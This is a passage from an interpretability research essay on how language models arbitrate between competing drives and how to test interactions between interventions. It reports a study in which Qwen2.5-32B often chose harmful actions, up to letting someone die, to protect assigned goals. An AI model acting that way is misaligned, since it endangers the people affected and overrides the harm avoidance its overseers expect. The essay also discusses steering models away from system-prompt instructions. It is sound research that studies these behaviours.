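The objection is right about choices already observed, but it is weaker for interventions, because the two descriptions predict different results. If there are two drives, weakening one should leave behavior intact in many situations where only the other matters. Further training that removes the reward for one outcome should mostly affect the pursuit of that outcome. If there is a single utility, changing one shared quantity, such as how steeply the network discounts delayed rewards, should alter the pursuit of every outcome by the amount that the utility formula predicts. And if the network learned that some new outcome was worth twice as much as cheese, it should trade that outcome against the corner correctly without further training.

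Researchers could also test which description needs fewer assumptions. They could fit a two-drive model and a single-utility model with the same number of adjustable parameters to half the mazes, then test both on the other half and on runs with interventions. If the single-utility model needed a new term for every new kind of maze while the two-drive model kept predicting well, the two-drive model would be the better description, even though a complicated enough utility could match its predictions.

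The answer may still differ between parts of a network. A network could compute two drives separately in its middle layers and then add them into one score for each action. Interventions in the middle layers would support a description with two drives, but interventions after the addition would show only a single utility.

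## Evidence from language models that must resolve a conflict

Language models face more kinds of conflict than a mouse in a maze. Researchers have studied four kinds, in which a goal requires a harmful act, two values conflict, a user contradicts a developer, or a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Whether any of them involves arbitration depends partly on whether the things in conflict are drives.

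### Goals against harms

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choices in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by doing harm. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms ranged from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts, and the model answered each with a single letter. They measured the logit for the harmful option minus the logit for refusing, averaged over ten versions of the prompt.

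They estimated the importance of the goals and the severity of the harms without using these conflicts. For every pair of goals, they asked the model which would be worse to lose. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each goal i a number uᵢ such that

P(losing goal i is worse than losing goal k) = 1/(1 + exp(uₖ − uᵢ))

They did the same for pairs of harms. The resulting scales agreed with the model's answers on 99% of the goal pairs and 98% of the harm pairs. Finally, they predicted the logit difference D in each conflict from

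D = α + β₁G − β₂H

where G is the importance of the goal and H is the severity of the harm. If the formula is right, swapping one goal for another changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the harm, so the interaction contrast for any two goals and any two harms is zero.

To test the formula, they fitted it to some of the conflicts and measured how much of the variance it explained in the rest:

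| What the model includes | Variance explained in withheld conflicts |
|---|---|
| Goal importance only | 23.4% |
| Harm severity only | 30.2% |
| Importance and severity, added | 55.8% |
| With an offset for each category of harm | 59.0% |
| With a product term, G × H | 59.2% |
| A separate additive effect for every goal and harm | 81.0% |
| Separate effects and their own product term | 88.8% |

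The additive formula did almost as well when they withheld every conflict involving a particular goal (54.4%) or a particular harm (55.7%).

The product of importance and severity adds little, but an interaction could take other forms, so the last two rows test for one more broadly. The best additive model leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a more flexible product term reduces this to about 11%. The interaction is therefore real but accounts for only about 8% of the total variance. The scores are for withheld conflicts, so overfitting can't explain the improvement.

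Jaipersaud and Creager also looked for protected values, which people refuse to trade at any price. If training had made the model treat honesty this way, it should refuse deceptive acts more strongly than their severity predicts. Adding an offset for each category of harm improved the predictions only slightly, which they take as evidence that the model does not protect whole categories. But an offset is additive, whereas refusing to commit some harm for any goal would be an interaction, because the goal's importance would stop mattering for that harm.

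The pattern would be hard to see in probabilities because most were close to 0 or 1. Across sampled answers, the model nearly always refused in 62 of the 252 conflicts and nearly always chose harm in 135.

### What the additive result leaves open

Jaipersaud and Creager varied the prompts, not the activations, so their result describes how the model's answer depends on the goal and the harm. Many internal computations could produce that dependence.

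It also fits a single objective. Suppose an agent assigns one penalty to losing the goal and another to doing the harm, and chooses between them with a softmax. The log-odds of harm are then the penalty for losing the goal minus the penalty for doing the harm, which has the same form as the fitted formula. Two separate drives, one to pursue goals and one to avoid harm, could give the same log-odds, as in the earlier example of hunger and thirst.

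The prompt assigns the 14 goals, so they are not separate drives. One disposition to pursue assigned objectives could account for all of them. Avoiding harm is a better candidate for a learned drive, since safety training targets harmful behavior directly. But some goals and harms involve the same concern, so even a model that cared only about human welfare would weigh a hundred deaths against one.

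Interventions whose effects add when the model gives a one-letter answer may not have additive effects on the rate of harmful behavior. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts with tools. It took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs, but 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. The harmful rate is the share of runs that reach a decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. An intervention that helps the model find the facts will therefore interact with one that makes it more willing to do harm, even if neither affects how the model weighs the goal against the harm.

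### Values that share one axis

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for a comparison between values inside the model. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. For example, a request for help knocking down a wasp nest sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In most of their tests, the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) stated which value should take priority. Another language model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and they used the difference between the two scores as the outcome.

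They predicted this outcome from the model's activations. Let z be the activation's coordinates along a few directions that all the values share. Each value i has a loading λᵢ, and the predicted margin between values i and j is

(λᵢ − λⱼ)·z

This looks like the comparison variable that arbitration requires, because it is the difference between two terms, one for each value. Researchers can also use it to predict conflicts they have not fitted. For example, they can learn the loadings for honesty and privacy from conflicts with other values, then subtract one from the other to predict a conflict between the two.

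Che and Wu tested such predictions in five models. They scored them by AUROC, the probability that a readout ranks a randomly chosen response with one outcome above a randomly chosen response with the other. Guessing scores 0.5, and the composed readouts averaged 0.69 to 0.81. The readouts did better when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy than when both were protective, such as privacy and fairness.

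The composed directions also worked for steering. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Che and Wu set the activation's component along a direction to a fixed negative or positive number. Switching from negative to positive moved the outcome by an average of 42.8 points over eight pairs of values, on a scale from −100 to 100. Directions fitted to each pair moved it by 59.0 points, and random directions by 3.2. Che and Wu used only one random direction per pair, and some of these had large effects, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single pair.

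These results do not show that each value can change separately. In the main tests, z was a single number, and adding a second coordinate changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. Any intervention on a single coordinate affects all the values at once. Suppose the loadings are 2 for harmlessness, 1 for privacy and −1 for helpfulness. Raising z from 1 to 2 increases the margin of privacy over helpfulness from 2 to 4, but it also increases the margin of harmlessness over helpfulness from 3 to 6.

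The steering results also suggest a common component. In a test on ten pairs, steering along the shared axis moved outcomes by 52.1 points on average, compared with 50.4 for each pair's own direction. When Che and Wu steered one pair with a direction fitted to another, the outcome moved the intended way by more than 10 points in 86% of 90 combinations.

A single disposition to either do what the user asks or hold back could explain much of this, and also why the readouts work best when helpfulness or autonomy is involved. It can't be only a tendency to refuse, because removing a refusal direction from the activations preserved most of the readout's accuracy. It also doesn't depend on an explicit instruction about priorities. On requests without such an instruction, the readouts scored 0.73 to 0.79 before the model had written anything, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.47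 to 0.54.

Conflicts between protective values are a better test of separate drives, but the evidence from them is weak. Che and Wu used ten pairs to predict the direction for honesty against privacy in Qwen2.5-14B, and the predicted direction pointed the wrong way in 88% of resampled datasets. Only one of the ten pairs involved privacy, so the error may come from too little data. Adding six more pairs improved the prediction.

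Steering also does not show that the model normally uses this axis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that an intervention can change a decision through later computation that does not occur when the model reaches the same decision naturally. If the axis carries the comparison, holding it fixed should stop a change in the stated priority from affecting the response. Che and Wu held it fixed, but their main steering results are for requests with no stated priority. They say identifying the model's own mechanism will take further causal tests.

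### Instructions from two sources

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. The eight models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model. When there was no conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time.

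In Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest rate, the best linear classifier trained on the activation at the last token before the response predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the conflict, the wording of the instructions and the source of each one reached 0.80. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome beyond these facts. This is unsurprising, since the model must represent the outcome somewhere to produce it.

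It is less clear that one variable represents the outcome of every conflict. In two other models, classifiers trained on one category of instruction and tested on another had an average accuracy of 0.50 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.56 (gpt-oss-20b), compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when trained and tested on the same category. If a single variable represented "the system prompt is winning", the classifiers should have transferred better. However, they were not very accurate within a category either, so the test is weak.

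Llama-3.1-8B can be steered by adding the average of four directions, each from a classifier trained on a different conflict. This raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, not counting broken or repetitive responses. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. High decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction will control the choice.

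At a strength of 5, the average of the four directions also gave more compliance (39.5%) than any of them did separately (11% to 26%). If the four directions are perpendicular, the average contains half of each, so additive effects would give at most about 31%. The directions therefore seem to reinforce one another. But a compliance rate can grow faster than linearly even when effects add in log-odds, and the researchers did not measure the logits for combinations of directions.

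Some of the steering may act on the format of the answer instead of the choice between sources. In the JSON conflict, compliance reached 85% when the system prompt asked for plain English but stayed near its minimum when it asked for JSON. A push toward plain English would produce the same pattern. However, in two of the other conflicts, bulleted against numbered lists and "Hello" against "Greetings" as the first word, steering worked whichever option the system prompt asked for.

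The conflict here is between instructions, so one disposition to follow instructions could cover both sources. A rule about which source has priority could determine which instruction the model follows, and the internal signal could record the result.

### Remembered facts against copied text

Earlier research examined conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in 30%.

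In GPT-2 Small, two attention heads supplied about 70% of the total contribution in favor of the true answer. One is head 7 of layer 10, the copy-suppression head described earlier. Both lower the false answer's logit and do little to raise the true answer's. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention from the last token to the false answer by five in these heads, which raised the share of true answers to 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B also raised it to 50%. They made these changes after the softmax, so the other attention weights stayed the same.

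Ablating both heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. This does not show whether the two heads interact, because we would also need to know the effect of ablating each one alone.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress only false answers. They replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one and strengthened the same heads. GPT-2 Small's share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads therefore suppress copied words whether or not they are true. Strengthening random heads in the same layers by similar amounts left most answers unchanged.

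The true answers also were not always remembered facts, since 62% of the GPT-2 prompts had the answer in the subject's name, as "Honda Aviator" includes the manufacturer. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer, or disabling the one that most favored the false answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They note that their method, which converts each head's output directly into logits, may miss important heads in this model.

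Recall and copying are sources of information, not drives toward different outcomes. Both help a model trained only to predict the next word, because text often states facts and often repeats itself. The model also does not seem to give the false answer because it is obeying the word "Redefine". When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced that word with "Fact Check", GPT-2 Small gave the true answer less often, in 3.4% of cases compared with 5.0% for the same prompts with "Redefine".

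### A prompt change and a head change together

Dotsinski and colleagues also turned the second sentence of the prompt into a question, so that the model could no longer simply finish a repeated sentence. They tested both formats with and without strengthening the two heads, which provides the four conditions needed for an interaction contrast. Among responses that gave either the true or the false answer, the share of true answers was:

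| | Heads unchanged | Attention multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The contrast is 94.0 − 46.1 − 49.8 + 5.0, or about +3 percentage points, and −0.03 in log-odds. The two changes seem to add almost perfectly on both scales.

But with both changes, about a third of the responses gave neither answer. If we count these responses, the shares of true answers are 5.0%, 44.6%, 49.8% and 63.5%, and the contrast is −26 points. The apparent additivity depends on leaving out responses that the combined changes disrupted. The two formats also used different sets of prompts, and the log-odds come from overall shares instead of an average over prompts, so neither contrast is a precise estimate.

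### One evaluation of the options

Some studies have steered a variable that seems to represent how good an option is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a single direction predicted which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose, and steering along it changed the choice. A direction trained on the model's default persona also steered the choices of other personas. Like any intervention made after the point where drives might be added together, this steering cannot show whether the variable is a single objective or the sum of several drives.

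In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-it to maximize its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, but added that choosing 3 would cause it pain or, in other prompts, that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. Steering along the difference between the average activations for pleasure and pain shifted the logit difference between 2 and 3. Tests on individual attention heads suggested that the effect was spread over many of them. They steered only the pleasure–pain side of the trade-off, so the experiment does not show whether the pursuit of points can change separately.

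*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides stronger evidence that training creates a disposition. Berg and Kaiser had models process text about two meaningless "zones", and steered them toward positive or negative feelings only during the text about one zone. After the steering was turned off, five of seven models tended to prefer the zone that had received the more positive steering, even though the visible text was identical in all conditions. Steering with random directions had much smaller effects. In one family of models, the effect was nearly absent before post-training and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on preferences between responses.

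The steering had an equally large effect on the models' predictions of what another person would choose, even if that person had never visited either zone. The models may therefore have learned that one zone was better and applied that evaluation to anyone's choice, rather than acting on a drive to seek positive states.

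## Tests that separate the explanations

An interaction between two interventions could come from the network's arithmetic, from the task or from arbitration, and the conflict experiments do not show which. Researchers can remove the arithmetic sources one at a time and measure how much of the interaction remains, or they can test predictions that follow from arbitration. Existing results mostly involve single interventions or tasks without competing drives, so these tests are still largely untried on pairs of drives.

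| Test | What it addresses | Existing results |
|---|---|---|
| Measure log-odds | The final softmax | Steering combined with example answers |
| Freeze denominators and attention | Normalization and attention weights | Backup heads (denominators only), circuit tracing (both) |
| Use a network without LayerNorm | Normalization | Single heads, confidence neurons |
| Vary the doses | Saturation at large doses | Heads in the names task |
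| Compare with other directions and natural sizes | Interactions that any large push produces | Single steering vectors, sets of ablated heads |
| Compare with control networks | Interactions without a second drive | Compiled programs (trained controls are a proposal) |
| Compare conflict with agreement | Whether the interaction needs a conflict | None for drives (a proposal) |
| Hold the comparison variable fixed | Whether one variable carries both drives' effects | Backup heads, a state-tracking task (for drives, a proposal) |

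### Choosing the measure

To measure log-odds, an experimenter records the difference between two answers' logits in all four runs, computes the contrast on each prompt and averages the results. This removes the interactions that the final softmax creates, as in the earlier example where the effects of two interventions added in log-odds but not in probability.

The same problem arises outside softmax models. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that addition is a poor baseline for drug combinations, because drugs can't block more than 100% of a process. If two drugs each block 60%, adding the effects gives 120%. The paper instead uses Bliss independence, in which each drug blocks 60% of what the other leaves, for a total of 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 84%. Under this rule, effects add in the logarithm of the unblocked share, not in log-odds. The right scale therefore depends on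 how the system produces the outcome. Log-odds suit a language model because its last step is a softmax.

Tests based on distance can also mislead. Suppose an audit measures how far a group's answers lie from the average, and flags a combined group if it lies farther away than either part. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) proves that this rule flags every combination of two perpendicular shifts, even if the shifts add exactly. For example, shifts of 3 and 4 give a combined distance of 5, which is greater than either. If the shifts point strongly against each other, the combined distance is smaller than the larger shift, and the rule can miss a real interaction.

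The log-odds method works best when each answer is a single token. If two answers have several tokens each, the model predicts their later tokens from different preceding text, so the softmax denominators no longer cancel. The study of goals and harms avoided this problem because each answer was one letter.

Sometimes researchers have only a model's score to work with. *PRISM* (2026) used language models to grade answers and instructed them to give more or less weight to two qualities at once. The interactions were 0.30 or 0.34 times as large as the separate effects, depending on the wording. According to the paper, the instructions might have changed how the model weighted the qualities, or the score might be a curved function of the weights, and these measurements can't distinguish between the two. Separating such explanations requires intervening inside the network.

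### Freezing denominators and attention

To freeze these quantities, the experimenter first runs the network without any intervention and stores every normalization denominator and attention pattern. The runs with A, with B and with both then use the stored values instead of recomputing them. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 0, 0), the denominator stays at 3, the readout is 1 in all four runs, and the contrast of +0.27 disappears.

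A useful check is to replay the unmodified run with the stored values, which should leave the output unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this for GPT-2 Small and reproduced the logits to within 0.001. After the name movers were ablated, freezing the denominators preserved most of the backup heads' growth but pushed the average growth of the other heads from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore made the backups harder to distinguish from the other heads.

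Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze both quantities in order to trace how a language model arrives at a particular token. They first train a transcoder to imitate the MLP layers with features that are mostly inactive on any one input. For the prompt under study, they replace the MLP layers with these features, fix the attention patterns and denominators at their original values, and add constants that correct the transcoder's errors. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the input to each feature t is a sum:

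input to t = Σ (activity of source s) × (weight from s to t)

In this replacement model, a feature's input comes from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error corrections. The feature's output is zero if its input is below a threshold and equal to its input otherwise. The effects of two interventions therefore add exactly, unless the interventions move some feature across its threshold.

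The method does not explain why attention goes where it does. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The tracing shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended to it because the word before it matched. In another, the model picks option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended. The tracing leads back to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but does not show how the model selected the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are of little help when the important computation happens in attention. Arbitration might be such a case, since it also involves selecting among options.

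Freezing the denominators also has a drawback. When an 18-layer model and its frozen replacement were perturbed in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. Over further layers the effects diverged, especially in size. Attention was fixed in both models, and the suspected cause is the frozen denominators. The divergence matters for interactions because a contrast depends on the sizes of effects as well as their directions.

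Freezing a quantity can enlarge an interaction. Suppose a unit applies tanh to the sum of the second and third entries after normalization. Starting from (3, 0, 0), adding 4 to either of those entries gives an output of 0.66, and adding 4 to both gives 0.85, so the contrast is −0.48. With the denominator frozen at 3, the outputs are 0.87 and 0.99, and the contrast is −0.75. The unfrozen denominator grows with the additions and reduces their effect, so freezing it lets them drive the unit further into saturation. The change in the contrast under freezing therefore does not always equal the frozen quantity's contribution.

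### Repeating the experiment without LayerNorm

An experimenter can use a network fine-tuned to work without the normalization denominator, such as the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm, instead of freezing the denominator during a run. The experimenter should measure the interaction in three models: the original, one without LayerNorm, and one that kept LayerNorm but had the same amount of fine-tuning. The comparison between the last two matters most, because fine-tuning alone can change an interaction. The experimenter may need to find the steering vectors again in each model, since fine-tuning may have changed their directions.

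Baroni and colleagues warn that the models' internals are similar but not identical, so if an interaction disappears, the missing division may not be the reason. GPT-2 also wasn't trained as an assistant, so it is poorly suited to studying a drive to please the user. The test is most useful alongside freezing, which leaves the weights unchanged but makes the network run in a way it wasn't trained to.

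### Varying the doses

Two interventions may interact at large doses because of a local coupling, which is also present at small doses, or because of a threshold that only large doses reach. If the coupling is local, the contrast at small doses is proportional to the product of the two doses, as in the earlier rule.

A grid of doses shows where in the dose range an interaction arises. Suppose one network computes x·y and another computes max(0, x + y − 1). Raising both inputs from 0 to 1 gives a contrast of 1 in each network. If we divide each increase into four equal steps and run all 25 combinations, we get a grid of 16 small squares whose contrasts always sum to the full contrast. In the first network, every square contributes 0.0625. In the second, the four squares along the threshold x + y = 1 contribute 0.25 each and the others contribute nothing.

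Experiments on the names task show fairly smooth dose responses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved one head's activation gradually toward its value on another prompt, while the change to the rest of the model stayed the same. For six heads with different functions, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as one would expect from scaling just one of two doses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* scaled down the name movers and then measured the damage from ablating a backup head:

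| Share of the name movers' output removed | Fall in the logit difference from ablating a backup head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups become more important in nearly equal steps, so this interaction does not depend on a mechanism that activates only after complete removal.

Steering can behave differently at high strengths. Bigelow and colleagues' formula adds the effects of steering and example answers in log-odds. They limited it to multiples of the steering vector up to 3 for three personas and 1.5 for two others, because more steering beyond those limits no longer moved the answer consistently in one direction. A non-additive effect at a strength of 10 would therefore be weak evidence about how the model combines influences in normal use.

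Small doses are hard to study if the outcome is a sampled answer. At a quarter of both doses, a local interaction is a sixteenth as large, so measuring it with the same relative precision requires about 256 times as many samples. Logits avoid most of this problem because they involve no sampling. One can also calculate the local coupling uᵀHv directly. Zhang and Wang's method computes Hv for a single patch, and its dot product with a second vector u would give the cross term. If uᵀHv predicts the contrast at small doses but not at large ones, another source of curvature is affecting the results at large doses.

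Arbitration, in which the stronger drive wins, also produces a threshold, so finding a threshold does not rule it out. Local coupling is not enough to establish arbitration, because shared denominators and gated neurons also cause coupling.

### Other directions and natural sizes

Two large interventions may interact regardless of what they represent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) combined pairs of steering vectors for different traits, and every method of combining them reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%. One trait often dominated the other. This could look like competition between two drives, so a researcher who sees it with honesty and eagerness to please should also test unrelated pairs, such as formality and a preference for short sentences.

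In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how much these comparisons matter for a single vector. They gave a Qwen model examples of present-tense verbs paired with their past tenses, and a Llama model English words paired with their Spanish translations. Shuffling the answers among the examples hid the task. A steering vector, made from the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts, restored much of the correct behavior.

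The steering vectors were much longer than the typical difference between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts: 77 times as long in Qwen (210.8 against 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.2 against 0.78). The effects below are changes in the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative, scaled so that 1 equals the effect of inserting the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

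| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Four other directions, as long as the steering vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

In Llama, the effect depended on the vector's direction. In Qwen, three of the other directions, including a steering vector for another task, worked slightly better than the intended one. Only the random direction, at 0.175, was much weaker. If the random direction had been the only control, Qwen's steering vector would have wrongly looked specific to its task.

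In a test of interactions, the comparison pairs should match the original pair in vector length and the angle between the vectors, and preferably in how much each vector overlaps with the residual stream. They should include both meaningful and random directions. Their separate effects should also match in size, since a weak intervention can hardly interact with anything. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used similarly matched controls for ablations. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, it selected the 16 whose removal best matched that of the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so strong disturbance alone can't explain the interaction between the name movers and the backups.

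Testing vectors at their natural size is stricter. If the product rule held down to that size, two vectors 77 times their natural size would interact about 6,000 times more strongly than natural changes would. However, a failure at natural size doesn't show that the direction plays no role. Shih and colleagues changed only the last token at one layer, and the model could hold the relevant information at other positions or build it up over several layers.

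### Control networks

The comparisons so far are all within one network. Testing whether a second objective affects the interaction requires networks whose objectives are known.

Compiled transformers are a partial version of this, because each one runs a program that someone has written. Most of the compiled models tested showed practically no interactions. In the rest, an interaction can appear where the program compares two quantities, such as two counts, even though the program has no drives.

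GPT-2 is a different kind of example because its developers trained it only to predict the next token. On the names task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 118 heads outside the known circuit. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when they also ablated the circuit's 26 heads. Ablating the circuit therefore seems to switch the outside heads from raising the logit difference to lowering it, although the task has no obvious competing goals.

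A more direct experiment would train small agents in mazes that contain food and water. One group would receive a reward only for food, and another separate rewards for food and water. Water is irrelevant to the first group, so interventions on it might have no effect and therefore no interaction. A third group should therefore also seek only food but lose time when it crosses water, so that water affects its choices without being a goal. All three groups need the same architecture, mazes and amount of training, and each should include many agents with different random starting weights.

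The experimenter would find a food vector and a water vector in each agent and measure their interaction at forks where the paths diverge. The contrast would have some value as an indicator of a second drive, at least for agents of this kind, but only if it differed reliably between the second and third groups. The task itself may require an interaction because water causes a delay, so the experimenter should first calculate the contrast an ideal food-seeking agent would show.

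The training reward doesn't determine what the network learns. An agent trained on two rewards might compute only their total, and one trained on a single reward might acquire an extra habit, like the maze agent's tendency to head for the corner. Each agent would therefore need an independent check, such as whether it pursues food as well as before after further training without the water reward. Such checks could be easier in networks with few nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller in these networks than in ordinary networks with similar loss. Having fewer nonzero weights also leaves fewer routes by which interventions could interact, so all the groups would have to be equally sparse.

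### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher steers a model against honesty and against eagerness to please, measures the log-odds of the honest answer, and also tests 50 random pairs of vectors matched in length and angle.

| What is frozen | Contrast for the two drives | Average contrast for random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Denominators | −0.4 | −0.3 |
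| Denominators and attention | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Measuring the interaction in log-odds rules out the final softmax as the source of the −0.7. Freezing the denominators reduces the interaction by 0.3, and freezing attention as well reduces it by another 0.1. The remaining −0.3 probably comes from the MLP layers, but it is no larger than the average for random pairs, so it is no reason to think that these two vectors are special. The spread across random pairs also matters: if most fell between −0.5 and −0.1, a remainder of −0.3 would be typical, while one of −0.9 would need an explanation.

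How much of the interaction is attributed to the denominators and how much to attention can depend on which is frozen first. If the researcher freezes attention first, the contrast might go from −0.7 to −0.5, and freezing the denominators would then bring it to −0.3, as before. The denominators would now account for 0.2 instead of 0.3, and attention for 0.2 instead of 0.1. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the denominators cause three sevenths of the interaction and attention one seventh.

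The order matters because each head computes its scores from normalized activations, so a change in a denominator also changes the attention weights. Freezing either the denominators or the attention weights blocks the part of the interaction that passes through both. Here that part is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, and it is counted toward whichever source is frozen first. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.25 for the denominators and 0.15 for attention, but splitting the shared part equally is only a convention. Reporting the contrast with nothing frozen, with each source frozen alone and with both frozen is more informative.

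In the first row of the table, where nothing is frozen, the two drives interact more strongly than random pairs by 0.3. This excess disappears under freezing. The steering vectors may overlap more with the residual stream than random vectors do, and so affect the denominators more. Or the model may have used attention to balance honesty against eagerness, in which case freezing switched that process off.

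### When freezing removes the arbiter

The main objection to freezing attention is that it removes the interaction along with the mechanism that weighs one goal against another. In the earlier example, a head gives a weight of 0.73 to the goal of honesty and 0.27 to the goal of pleasing the user. Lowering the honesty goal's score by 1 would normally make the weights equal. If the experimenter freezes the attention pattern, the weights stay at 0.73 and 0.27 however much the scores change.

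The objection is right, so the test is more informative when the excess over random pairs survives. If the excess remains after freezing the attention weights, changes in those weights can't be its source. If it disappears, it passed through attention, but the test doesn't show whether the head was resolving a conflict between drives or merely dividing its weight among tokens.

However, freezing the attention weights doesn't remove every arbiter that uses attention, because the information each head carries can still change. For example, an arbiter would still work if a head copied the strengths of both drives to the last token with constant weights and an MLP layer then compared them.

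The objection also applies to denominators. If a stream contained only two perpendicular parts with lengths a and b, normalization would change the first part's length to a/√(a² + b²), which depends on their relative strength. With a = 3 and b = 4, this length is 0.6, and removing the second part raises it to 1. In a real stream, many other components contribute to the denominator, so two drives could be compared this way only if they made up a large part of the vector.

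To find a possible arbiter, the experimenter can freeze heads one at a time instead of all at once. Head H is a candidate if the excess disappears when H alone is frozen but remains when every other head is frozen. The experimenter can then copy H's attention pattern from a run with weakened honesty into an otherwise normal run. If the answer changes as it did when honesty was weakened, then weakening honesty affects the choice through that pattern. Whether this effect is arbitration depends on what H's weights respond to.

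### Conflict and agreement

If an interaction comes from a process that resolves conflicts between drives, it should be strongest when the drives disagree. The proposed test applies the same two interventions, at the same doses, to three kinds of prompt. In the first, a user asks the model to confirm a false belief, so honesty and eagerness to please favor different answers. In the second, the belief is true, so both favor confirming it. The third is a neutral question with no sign of what the user hopes to hear, so only honesty is relevant.

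A shared denominator should produce an interaction in all three cases. An arbiter that acts only in conflicts should produce an interaction mainly when the belief is false. The conflict studies described earlier could supply many of the prompts, but they would need matching prompts in which the same values or instructions agree.

Mechanical interactions can also depend on conflict. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and two interventions each lower the first token's score by 1. If the first token starts 6 points ahead, the interaction contrast in its attention weight is −0.007. If it starts 2 points ahead, the contrast is −0.081, more than ten times as large. Prompts with closely matched alternatives may therefore show larger interactions just because fewer units are saturated.

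The researcher should match the prompts on their starting log-odds and also test unrelated pairs of vectors on them. If the contrast for the two drives goes from −0.2 in agreement to −0.6 in conflict, and the contrast for unrelated pairs goes from −0.15 to −0.5, most of the change is not specific to honesty or eagerness. The result would be more interesting if the unrelated pairs stayed near −0.15, because that would suggest the change is specific to the two drives.

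A negative result would not rule out arbitration. A network that subtracts one drive's strength from the other's can show a contrast of zero in every kind of prompt, as in the earlier example of hunger and thirst. The network might also compare the drives all the time, even when both favor the same answer.

### Holding the comparison variable fixed

The most specific test requires a candidate for the comparison variable d, such as a direction in a middle layer whose value rises with honesty and falls with eagerness. The experimenter records its value in the unmodified run, resets it to that value in the runs with A, with B and with both, and measures the choice again. If d carries the comparison, the interaction should disappear, and so should the separate effects of A and B on the choice. If only the interaction disappears, d is involved in it but is not the only route from the drives to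 the answer.

The logit difference would always pass this test, so the candidate should come well before the output. Holding the candidate fixed should also leave unrelated behavior intact.

Holding any influential part of a network fixed can change the result, so even when the effect is large, the experimenter needs to hold comparable variables fixed as controls. After ablating the name movers, *Conditional Co-Ablation* held different sets of eight heads at their normal outputs. Holding the known backup heads lowered the logit difference by 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average (standard deviation 0.37). Holding eight heads chosen because they tend to be active along with the name movers lowered it by 1.97, although these heads were a worse match for the backups' function in another test.

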